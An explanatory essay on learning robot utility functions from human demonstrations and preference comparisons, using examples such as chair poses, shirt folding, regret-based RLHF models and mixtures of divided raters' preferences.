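
Consider a simplified classroom, with invented scores for comfort and for the view of the blackboard.

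| Seat | Comfort | View of blackboard |
|---|---|---|
| Chair she chose | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Sofa at the back | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Stool at the front | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Floor by the wall | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If she prefers her chair to the sofa, the weight on the view must be more than 0.4 times the weight on comfort, and if she also prefers it to the stool, less than 2.5 times. Comparing the chair with the floor doesn't narrow this range, because the floor has a worse view and is less comfortable, so any positive weights rank it below the chair.

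Most random alternatives are likely to be obviously bad choices, like the floor. A program that places bodies at random in an office will produce many that lie across desks or slump against cupboards, and few that sit in a slightly less convenient chair. If 3,900 of 4,000 alternatives were absurd, a function that had learned only to avoid absurd positions could satisfy 97.5% of the inequalities and still be useless for choosing between two chairs. Generating more alternatives with the same program won't help much, so it would be more useful to film people choosing among several good seats.

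The rational-choice assumption also requires an accurate list of the available options. Someone who takes the last free chair in a crowded meeting will appear to prefer it to every other chair in the room, unless the researchers exclude the occupied chairs from the comparison.

### What the chair system learned

In the simulated sittings that matched what people did, weight rested on the hips almost every time. The upper legs and lower arms often carried fairly large forces. The feet often touched something but carried little, and the head and upper arms seldom touched anything. Zhu and colleagues treat the usual range of force on each body part as its comfort interval.

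A comfort interval seems hard to fit into a linear score, which can favour more force or less but not a moderate amount. An engineer could divide the force into bands and give each band its own weight, or score the force by its distance from an ideal value, as Kingston and Egerstedt did, but the published formula shows neither step.

The researchers fitted the function three times, adding one kind of feature at a time, and looked at the top-ranked poses in the room used for training.

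| Features used | Top-ranked poses |
|---|---|
| Forces only | Stable and casual, with some bodies lying on the desk or upside down |
| Forces and spatial relations | Upright and facing the monitor |
| All three kinds | The most natural, without poses whose walking cost differed greatly from the demonstrations |

Lying on a desk may be comfortable, but people came to the office to work, and the spatial features capture that preference through the direction people faced. The upside-down poses are harder to explain this way. Resting on one's head is uncomfortable in any room, so the force weights alone probably did not capture comfort very well. Zhu and colleagues attribute these poses to the missing spatial and walking features. Adding the spatial features did remove them, but a body that is upright and facing the monitor is not necessarily comfortable.

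The force features let the system find seats that nobody had labelled as chairs. It proposed poses in ordinary rooms with chairs, in cluttered rooms with overlapping furniture, and in scenes very unlike the training data. In the cluttered and unfamiliar scenes, however, the researchers used only forces and walking cost. They do not explain why, but the spatial features depend on hand-made labels such as "desk with a monitor", and a preference for facing the monitor means little in a room without one. They therefore did not test unfamiliar scenes with the function that had produced the most natural poses in the training room.

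One failure shows how closely the function followed its examples. The filmed person sat in an armchair, and the simulation recorded forces on her arms. In the same room, the system gave low scores to poses near a chair without armrests, because nothing supported the arms there. She may have liked armrests, but she may just as well have picked the chair for its position, in which case the system wrongly treated the armrests as a reason to choose it. Footage of people choosing armless chairs when both kinds were free would have separated the two explanations. The paper does not report how many sittings the function was fitted to.

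The simulated furniture is also rigid, so a padded seat and a wooden one of the same shape produce the same forces and therefore the same utility, although most people could tell them apart within seconds. Zhu and colleagues list the rigid scenes and the boneless body as limitations.

### Four people rank the poses

To compare the system with human judgement, Zhu and colleagues asked four people to rank its highest-scoring poses. They plotted the human rankings against the system's for five test scenes and for the room used in training. The paper doesn't report a correlation coefficient, so readers can judge the agreement only by how close the points lie to the diagonal. It also doesn't report how well the four people agreed with one another, which would indicate the most agreement one could expect from the system.

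The test was partly independent of the training data. The system learned the function from people's filmed actions, while the raters gave explicit rankings, including rankings of poses in rooms that the system had not trained on. The comparison would be less independent if the raters were also among the people filmed, which is unclear from the paper.

A more serious weakness is that the system chose the options. People ranked only poses that had already scored highly, so they could not object that a good seat was missing. The armless chair could never have been among the options. An easy way to test for such omissions would have been to ask people to mark the best seats in a room and check where the system ranked them.

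Short lists also make agreement by luck more likely. The paper illustrates each of the five test scenes with three poses. If those were the poses the raters ranked, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six. The training room has seven poses, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so a close match there would be much less likely to happen by luck. But the function was fitted to that room, so a match there would be weaker evidence that it works in other scenes.

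Ordering only its top-scoring poses is a hard test for the system. The best few of several thousand poses may have nearly equal utilities, and people may hardly care which comes first, so poor agreement on such a list would be weak evidence against the function. A better survey would mix high-scoring, middling and low-scoring poses, and would compare the system with an older program that checks only the fit between body and object. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the simulated forces improved agreement with people, which was the main reason for simulating them.

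### Folding a shirt: why, how and what

Shukla and colleagues wanted a robot that could act on a learned preference, which takes more than a score, so they divided the task into three components. The first is utility, which is learned by combining several people's preferences and explains why someone performs a sequence of actions. The second is causal knowledge of how to reach each subgoal, which starts from what the robot has observed and grows with experience. The third is motor control, which determines what to move.

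The utility function's features are measured properties of the cloth. The researchers call these fluents, a long-standing term in AI for properties that can change over time. A shirt's width is a fluent because folding changes it. The researchers trained the function on ranked pairs of states taken from images, assuming that finished states rank above starting states.

Suppose a T-shirt lies flat. The causal component predicts that folding in the sleeves would raise its utility from 0 to 1, and that folding the shirt in half would raise it to 2 (all these numbers are invented). A robot that plans only one step ahead would fold the shirt in half. Suppose the causal component also predicts a utility of 4 if the sleeves are folded first and the shirt is then folded in half, but only 3 in the reverse order. A robot that plans two steps ahead would start with the sleeves, and the motor component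 would work out how the robot's arms can grip and move them. The correct order here follows from the causal component's predictions, and the utility function only has to score the result. Xie and colleagues later argued that the utility function should represent order itself.

This division makes failures easier to diagnose. If the robot produces a crooked shirt, an engineer can check whether the function scored the crooked shirt above a straight one, whether the robot expected a different result from its action, or whether the gripper missed. Each fault needs a different repair. The tuned diffusion policies of Moletta and colleagues don't have this division.

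Manning's *concept utility function in category machine learning*, a page of extracts from a textbook by Shukla, uses "utility function" in two ways. One is a function Q(s, a), the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The other scores a state alone. In the textbook, the function learned from videos of folding is of this second kind. Q depends on the robot's abilities as well as on people's preferences. If the robot has a weaker gripper, pulling a sleeve may become a poor action even though people's preferences haven't changed, while the function that scores states can stay the same.

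In the experiments, the robot learned to fold T-shirts from video and then proposed plans for garments it had never seen. The paper's abstract gives no rate of agreement with human judges. A good plan for a new garment shows that the three components can work together outside the training examples, but it doesn't show how closely the utility function matches human judgement. A robot with strong causal knowledge could fold a garment neatly using a rough utility function, as long as the function gave a folded garment a higher value than a heap of cloth.

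*Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, Shukla's dissertation, treats folding as one application of a more general way to represent tasks with uncertain results. It emphasises learning from few observations, and applies the same approach to a chatbot that learns to hold a conversation from a few transcripts. The chatbot's dialogue model outperformed the statistical methods of the time. Utility was central to both applications, but the chatbot's results don't show that the robot had learned what people like about folded shirts.

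### What the first and last frames can teach

In the textbook version of the method, each training pair consists of the first and last state of the shirt in a video. This works well for telling a folded shirt from an unfolded one, but no pair contains two finished shirts, which people would normally compare in a preference survey. The function can still use its learned weights to rank finished shirts, but those weights come from comparisons between unfolded and folded shirts.

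The starting position of the shirt in the videos can then determine which finished shirt scores higher. The following example uses invented measurements of two features, the area the shirt covers (1 when laid out flat) and its left–right symmetry. Every video ends with a shirt of area 0.25 and symmetry 0.95. One set of videos begins with a flat shirt (area 1, symmetry 1), and the other begins with a crumpled shirt (area 0.4, symmetry 0.4). For each set, the table shows the smallest weights that score the last state one point above the first, and the scores those weights give to two new shirts, a neat one (area 0.25, symmetry 0.95) and a lopsided one (area 0.24, symmetry 0.60).

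| Videos begin with | Weight on area | Weight on symmetry | Neat shirt | Lopsided shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flat shirt | −1.33 | −0.09 | −0.42 | −0.37 |
| A crumpled shirt | −0.46 | 1.69 | 1.49 | 0.90 |

A T-shirt spread out on a table is already symmetrical, so folding it cannot improve its symmetry and may slightly reduce it. The function trained on those videos therefore, if anything, penalises symmetry, and it ranks the lopsided shirt higher. The function trained on crumpled shirts ranks the two correctly. Both functions satisfy every training pair, and both would probably pass cross-validation on more first and last frames.

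Varying the starting positions would help, but adding comparisons between finished shirts would address the problem more directly. A few dozen answers from raters choosing between two decent folds could correct the weight on symmetry, while the videos would still show the large difference between folded and unfolded cloth. This is another reason to combine demonstrations with comparisons.

Units need the same care when a function is applied to new garments. If the feature is width in centimetres and adult shirts finish at 25, a child's shirt that measures 28 unfolded will score as almost finished. The function will still rank that shirt's states sensibly, since narrower remains better, but a robot that stops at a fixed utility will stop too early. Dividing the width by the garment's original width would fix this. Other features, such as sleeve position, have no obvious equivalent on a garment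 like a towel.

With hand-chosen features, an engineer can find such mistakes by reading the list of features and weights. A small number of videos is also enough, because there are few weights to fit. But the robot's utility function omits anything the engineer left off the list.

### How researchers have judged folded garments since

Later studies of garment folding have used human judgement at different stages. *UniFolding* (2023) uses human input to score possible grasp points on a garment. These scores are closer to what the textbook calls Q than to a utility function for finished shirts, because the value of a grasp depends on what the robot can do with the fabric afterwards. A person who rates a grasp point highly is predicting that it will lead to a good result. She may be wrong even though she knows exactly how she wants the shirt to look, for instance if the fabric slips from a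 gripper more easily than from her fingers.

In its flattening experiments, *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm* (2022) included a method that let a person freely choose, through a graphical interface, where the arm should pick up the garment and where it should put it down. The comparison is useful because the person and the software control the same arm. If the person does much better, the software is choosing poor actions. If the person also struggles, the limit is probably the arm or its set of movements, and a better utility function would not help.

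The same study shows how hard it is for a robot to acquire the causal knowledge that Shukla's plan relies on. The researchers had the robot perform 4,402 random actions, kept a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train a model that estimates which action turned one arrangement of cloth into another. Its estimates were off by an average of 24.9 pixels for actions that slid the fabric across the table, but 60.9 pixels for rarer ones such as folds. Random pulls seldom produce a fold, so the model gets the fewest examples of the movements that matter most. A demonstration video shows folds from the start, which supports Shukla and colleagues' decision to begin with observation and then add the robot's own experience.

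Other researchers measure shape instead of asking people. Knowable Magazine's *Why robots can't fold laundry* describes one such measure, intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area where the two halves of a fold overlap by the total area they cover, so a perfect fold scores 1. AdaFold, a system that tracks the cloth and adjusts its plan during the fold, scored 0.83 in a 2024 study.

A score of 0.83 is easier to interpret as a distance. If two equal rectangles slide apart by a distance d along a side of length L, their IoU is (L − d)/(L + d). For halves 30 centimetres long, 0.83 corresponds to a slip of about 2.8 centimetres, which most people would notice on a folded towel. IoU doesn't measure whether they would mind. A slip at the back of a shirt lowers the score as much as the same slip at the collar, and a deep crease doesn't lower it at all if the edges line up.

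IoU is still a good feature. It is easy to compute, doesn't depend on the rater's mood and means the same thing in every laboratory. To include it in a utility function, a researcher would have to show people folds with different amounts of overlap and find out how much overlap they would give up for, say, a smoother surface.

Preference data that cover several criteria separately are well suited to such questions. The fold_pants_preferences dataset collects preference labels for recorded attempts to fold trousers, with separate criteria for judging them. Suppose one pair of trousers has better-aligned legs and another has fewer creases. If a rater says only that she prefers the first, we don't learn why. If she also says that the first is better aligned and the second is smoother, we learn that alignment mattered more to her in this case, and we can check whether the robot's measurements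 match what she saw.

Separate criteria also help to find the cause of a disagreement between a robot and a person. If they disagree about which trousers are smoother, the smoothness feature is wrong. If they agree on every criterion but choose different trousers overall, the weights are wrong or a criterion is missing. A test should hold out a recording's labels on all criteria together, so that the function is not trained on the same trousers under another criterion.

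## Where does the learned utility depart from human preferences, and why?

A robot and a person might choose different trousers because the utility function omits a criterion, ignores the order of the steps, or rests on a wrong assumption about how people choose. People may also do things they wouldn't want a robot to copy, or want different things from one another. Any of these problems can produce an agreement rate of 70%, but each needs a different fix.

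### Missing features

Suppose people want a folded shirt to have a flat collar and don't care how high the folded stack is. The robot measures the stack's height but has no feature for the collar. The numbers below are invented.

| Shirt | Collar | Height | People's utility | Learned utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat | 3 cm | 2 | −6 |
| B | Crumpled | 4 cm | 0 | −8 |
| C, a thin summer shirt | Crumpled | 3 cm | 0 | −6 |
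| D, a thick winter shirt | Flat | 4 cm | 2 | −8 |

Raters compare A with B, and 88% pick A. B's crumpled collar also makes the stack higher, so the Bradley–Terry model can match the answers exactly with a weight of −2 per centimetre of height. The same function predicts that 88% of people will prefer C to D, but 88% prefer D. More answers about shirts like A and B would make the wrong weight more certain, and cross-validation on such shirts wouldn't reveal the problem.

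A flat collar and a lower stack usually coincide in only some pairs. Suppose every pair has one flat and one crumpled collar, the stacks differ in height by a centimetre, and the lower stack has the flat collar in 80% of pairs. People then choose the lower stack 73% of the time, so the fitted weight on height is about −1. The function agrees with 73% of the answers, below the agreement ceiling of 88%. The smaller weight makes the raters look careless, although they are as consistent as before.

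Bobu (2023) argues in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that engineers can't list every feature in advance. For a robot that hands someone a cup of coffee, most designers would think of efficient movement and the cup's angle, but might overlook how close the arm comes to the person or whether it carries the cup near an expensive laptop. People also differ over what counts as "close".

Bobu proposes having people teach the features directly, separately from the weights. They can teach one feature at a time with feature traces, which are recordings of a person guiding the arm so that the feature's value falls steadily from high to low. They can also teach all the features at once by judging which of the robot's movements are similar.

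The robot can also estimate how well its features explain what a person does. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and the robot's only features are height and distance from people, no set of weights will explain the push well. The robot should then learn little from the push, instead of inferring that the person wants the arm higher.

This kind of detection would fail for shirts A and B, because height explains those answers perfectly. It works better when the missing feature and its stand-in don't always vary together, but even then a careless rater can produce the same pattern. A neural network that learns from images needs no list of features, but it can still pick up false clues, as Tien and colleagues' feeding robot did.

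Conversely, raters sometimes miss something the robot measures, as when one of Lyu and colleagues' participants didn't see a collision. If several raters miss collisions, the fitted collision penalty will be too small. A better display might help, but adding features won't.

### Order and history

If folding the sleeves first and folding the shirt in half first produce the same finished shirt, a function that scores only finished shirts can't prefer either order. The utility in Xie and colleagues' method can, because it is non-Markovian, meaning that the value of a state depends on what came before it. In a sequence of h states, the i-th state contributes

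R(sᵢ) = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σ d(sⱼ, sᵢ), summed over all earlier states sⱼ

A learned ranking function determines whether each pair of states contributes +1, −1 or 0 to Kendall's rank correlation, and d is this contribution. The contributions add up to the correlation for the whole sequence.

Suppose the ranking function assigns 1 to a flat shirt, 2 to a shirt with its sleeves folded in, 0 to a shirt folded in half with its sleeves out, and 3 to a finished shirt. Folding the sleeves first gives the sequence 1, 2, 3, with a utility of 1. Folding the shirt in half first gives 1, 0, 3. Two of the three pairs in this sequence rise and one falls, so the utility is 0.33. The flat shirt contributes nothing at the start of a sequence, but it lowers the total if the robot opens the shirt again after folding in the sleeves.

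An engineer could instead add a penalty to an ordinary utility function for folding the shirt in half while its sleeves are still out. But the penalty needed can depend on the environment, as in the earlier example of an agent that had to reach a goal without first entering a bad state. Xie and colleagues used that example to compare their method with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Agents trained with either method in the first environment behaved perfectly there. In the second environment, only the agent trained with Xie and colleagues' method still behaved perfectly, while the other headed for the bad state.

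The advantage depended on the probability that differed between the two environments, which was 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Below 0.24, the two methods performed about equally well, and above 0.85, neither learned anything useful.

Xie and colleagues also invented a ritual in which a newcomer must fetch torches, then bamboo, then clay. Both methods learned how much of each to take. But in new surroundings that no longer forced the newcomer to visit the three places in order, only their method followed the right sequence, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

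The demonstrations for folding were 15 good folds that people made in a simulator. The outlines of two shirts can have different numbers of edges and corners, so the method builds its own features from relations that apply to any garment, such as "symmetric", rather than from the positions of particular sleeves. It starts with simple relations and adds whichever one best separates the demonstrations from sequences the model generates. The learned utility then guided the folding of clothes it had not been fitted to.

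Xie and colleagues show the results on new clothes as pictures and give no success rate, so we can't tell how often the method worked or how much the order-based utility contributed. The robot also started with a model of how cloth changes when folded, which would be much harder to obtain outside a simulator.

Whether people care about the order itself is a separate question. Xie and colleagues compare it to conventions such as stroke order in handwriting. But the demonstrators may have folded the sleeves first because it was easier or gave a neater shirt. In that case, a robot could work out the order from causal knowledge, as Shukla and colleagues' robot did. Researchers could test whether people care by showing raters two videos that differ in folding order but end with indistinguishable shirts. If the raters split evenly, a function that scores only the finished shirt misses little. If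 they clearly prefer sleeves first, the engineer can use an order-based utility or add a feature that records whether the sleeves were folded first.

### Judging decisions as well as results

When people compare short clips of a robot at work, the usual model assumes that they choose by partial return, the total utility collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choose by regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

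regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest total the robot could still collect from that state onwards. Both models put their quantity into the same logistic formula, with lower regret counting as better.

In an invented example, a finished shirt is worth 10 points. Each movement subtracts 1 point, except reaching across the table for the far sleeve, which subtracts 2. The best plan from a flat shirt is to make that reach and then three ordinary movements, so V(start) = 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. In clip A, the robot reaches for the sleeve and folds it in. In clip B, it pats the cloth twice and leaves the shirt as it was.

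| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| V(end) | 8 | 5 |
| Regret | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted share of choices, by partial return | 27% | 73% |
| Predicted share of choices, by regret | 88% | 12% |

Most people would surely pick A. Knox and colleagues give a similar example with two clips of cars. In the first, a car scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, and in the second, a car is unharmed but about to hit the wall. The second clip has the higher partial return.

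When results depend on chance, regret is the gap between the expected result of an action and that of the best action available. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

The choice between the two models hardly matters for photographs of finished shirts. They make the same predictions whenever both clips start from the same state and run to the end of the task, provided that actions have predictable results. The choice matters most in surveys that use short clips.

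Assuming partial return can also leave the utility function badly underdetermined. If we add 2 points to every step, the difference between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the model's predictions don't change. But a movement that scored −1 now scores +1, and the robot can score more by fiddling with the shirt for ever than by finishing it. Regret does change, because different actions are now best. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers from people who choose by regret, fitting the regret model recovers a function with the same best behaviour as the true one, which fitting the partial return model doesn't guarantee.

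The researchers tested the two models with people, using a game about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move carried a small penalty. They taught online workers this scoring in terms of money, then had each worker compare 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

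| Model | Loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column is the loss converted into a geometric average. Regret predicted the answers better than partial return, although neither model predicted individual answers well. There was also more direct evidence that partial return doesn't fully explain people's choices. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the route that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

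With about 180 answers or more, a tenth of the total, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model did so more often than the partial return model. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the model did worse than a van that moved at random.

One drawback of regret is that raters have to recognise good decisions, which is harder in tasks they know little about. The computer also has to estimate the best possible behaviour repeatedly as the weights change, whereas calculating partial return takes only a sum.

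In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters' answers fit the preference model. In one experiment, they showed each clip's partial return or regret beside it. In others, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities, or only reworded the question. They meant "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage choices by partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage choices by regret. Each group had about 40 people in the first experiment and 9 or 10 in the others.

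| Method | Target model | Did answers fit the model better? | Did the learned function improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
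| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The experiments give some support to the objection that answers shaped in this way fit the model without revealing more about what people want. After training in partial return, people's answers fitted the model much better, but the learned function got worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the underdetermination described above. Training in regret didn't shift answers in the new game. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. There was also less to gain from this training, because even untrained people's answers fitted the regret model fairly well.

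The effect of a question's wording can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh a route's result and the van's new position. Instead, it moved their answers significantly towards regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can reply that they did not change people's underlying goals. They had taught everyone the scoring, so they could check the learned functions against it, and most of the functions improved. A survey about shirts has no known scoring to check against, and if every rater has learned to answer by partial return, their answers can no longer show that the model was wrong. I would therefore train only some of the raters and compare their answers with everyone else's.

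### What people do and what they want

Palan and colleagues' example of the driver who wants a cautious car is based on a driving-simulator experiment. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. At a later session, each student rode as a passenger through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out telltale wobbles so that students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

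On average, students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012). On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the one they preferred, but only 0.40 with how they had actually driven. One student, riding in a car that replayed her own driving, complained that it left more room than she would have.

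The students varied a good deal around this average. Six of the 15 never preferred a different style to their own, and the shift towards caution was significant in only two of the four test tasks. In one of the others, students had driven so cautiously that on average they preferred a more aggressive style than their own. The significance test also treats several ratings from the same student as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence. Still, a robot that learned from these recordings would have driven in a way many of its passengers didn't want, and asking them whether it drove as they did wouldn't have revealed the problem.

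A similar gap appears in household tasks. Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera had people demonstrate tasks such as placing dishes in a dishwasher, then adjust how a robot arm repeated them. People wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had in their own demonstrations, according to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, a 2026 news release from the publisher, ELSP.

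One reason a demonstration may not match what a person wants is that she can't do any better. For example, the controls of a robot arm might tilt a cup whenever the arm moves sideways, so that she can only manage tilts between 20 and 60 degrees, and she shows 20. If the robot's model assumes she could have held the cup upright, the robot will infer that she wants it tilted. If the model includes only the tilts she could manage, the robot can infer that she chose the most upright one, and try 0 degrees itself.

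*I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends that a robot unsure of a person's options should underestimate what she can do. In a user study of three robot-arm tasks, some made harder by noise or by the controls, a robot that did this inferred what people wanted more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything. The method can overcorrect. If someone tilts a cup to pour, a robot that thinks she couldn't avoid tilting it will straighten it.

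The learned utility can also depart from a person's preferences because she wants the robot to behave differently than she does. The students in Basu and colleagues' study could have left more room between cars when they drove, so a better estimate of their abilities wouldn't have shown what they wanted as passengers. To learn that, the robot has to let people experience several driving styles and compare them. These comparisons were limited too, because the students could choose among only four styles and couldn't feel the car brake in the simulator.

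### When people want different things

Hertel and colleagues also looked for a way of moving that would suit everyone. They first checked their assumptions with ten people and a limited set of options, then had 20 others explore their preferences over several tasks. The options came from a Pareto front, meaning no option could be improved on one measure, such as smoothness, without getting worse on another.

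Preferences varied between people and between tasks. People wanted the robot to move differently when placing a dish in the dishwasher than when closing the door, especially in how smoothly it moved. They generally liked smooth, efficient movement, so a common starting utility function still makes sense. However, the tasks were short, and the study used only a robot arm.

A single utility function fitted to everyone can misrepresent a divided group. Suppose 60% of owners keep their shirts in a narrow drawer, and each extra centimetre of width lowers a shirt's utility to them by 2 points. The other 40% use an open shelf, and each extra centimetre raises it by 2 points. When two shirts differ by a centimetre, 58% of answers favour the narrower one. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a weight of −0.31, as if everyone slightly preferred narrow shirts. A robot that maximises this function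 will make shirts as narrow as it can and annoy the 40%.

A mixture model gives each group its own utility function:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ αₖ / (1 + exp(−(Uₖ(A) − Uₖ(B))))

Here Uₖ is the utility function of group k, αₖ is that group's share of the raters, and the sum runs over the groups. The two models make different predictions about large differences. If two shirts differ in width by 3 centimetres, the single function predicts that 72% of people will choose the narrower one, but only 60% will, because the shelf owners never come to prefer it. If the vote share levels off well below 100% as the difference between the shirts grows, the raters probably have divided preferences.

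A common way to fit a mixture has two steps, which the computer repeats until the results settle:

1. For each rater, estimate the chance that she belongs to each group, given the current utility functions.
2. Refit each group's function, counting each rater's answers in proportion to her chance of belonging to it.

In the example, a rater who has chosen the narrower shirt once has a 92% chance of being a drawer owner, and one who has chosen it three times has a 99.8% chance. This works because we know the three answers came from the same person. The groups are much harder to separate with anonymous single comparisons, so Myers and colleagues use full rankings.

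A robot with a utility function for each group of people still has to choose one for a new owner. It can ask her the questions on which the groups differ most, which takes far fewer answers than fitting a function for her alone. If a person's tastes match no group, none of the functions will fit well, and people with rare tastes are the least likely to have a group of their own. The number of groups should be chosen using held-out answers, because an extra group always improves the fit to the training data.

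Oliehoek and Siebert describe another approach, MORAL, which blends the functions learned from several experts. It keeps a range of possible weights for those functions and narrows that range by asking questions, so one robot can adapt to many preferences. Blending makes sense when people disagree about how to weigh speed against smoothness, but it works badly if half of them want the shirt folded 20 centimetres wide for the drawer and half want 30 for the shelf, because a 25-centimetre shirt might suit neither group.

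Some apparent differences in taste arise because the utility function lacks a relevant feature. The drawer owners and shelf owners may all want a shirt that fits where they keep it. If the robot measured the storage space, one function could serve both groups. Similarly, people in Hertel and colleagues' tasks could share a consistent preference about smoothness that depends on whether the robot is holding something breakable. Where an engineer can identify such a feature, adding it is better than using a mixture, because the robot can then adapt when someone's storage space changes.

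### How to find the cause of a disagreement

If a learned function agrees with 66% of people's answers about folded shirts, the checks below can help explain the disagreement on the rest. They start with the easiest to run and rule out simple explanations before testing more elaborate ones.

1. **Repeat the question.** Show each rater some of the same pairs again later, with left and right swapped. If raters repeat their answers 90% of the time, and all pairs are about equally hard, each gives her usual answer about 95% of the time. Carelessness then explains only a small part of the gap. If raters repeat their answers much less often, improve the display or the question before changing the function.
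2. **Check whether raters agree with one another.** If two raters agree on 82% of pairs, the agreement ceiling is about 90%, again assuming equally hard pairs. The function is then 24 points short for reasons that differences between people don't explain. If raters are consistent individually but often disagree with one another, fit a mixture or a function for each person.
3. **Inspect the features.** Find pairs of shirts whose measured features are almost identical, and show people photographs of them. Any function of those features, linear or not, must score the two shirts about equally. If 18 of 20 raters choose the same shirt, something is missing from the list, because coin tosses would produce a split that uneven only about once in 2,500 tries. Ask the raters what they noticed. Also measure a few shirts by hand, in case the feature is on the list but the camera gets it wrong. If no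 such pair turns up, check whether the function has the right shape, since a linear one can't represent a preference for a moderate width.
4. **Test another model of choice.** Show some pairs as photographs of the finished shirts and the same pairs as videos of the folding. If the majority changes, people are judging the movement as well as the result. Fit partial return, regret and an order-based utility to most of the video answers, and see which predicts the rest best. If the function came from demonstrations, have the people who gave them compare their own recordings with alternatives, without telling them which is which.

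Several causes can operate at once, so it helps to remeasure the agreement rate after each repair. If adding a collar feature raises the rate from 66% to 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the missing feature accounted for 14 points of the gap, and the other 10 still need an explanation.
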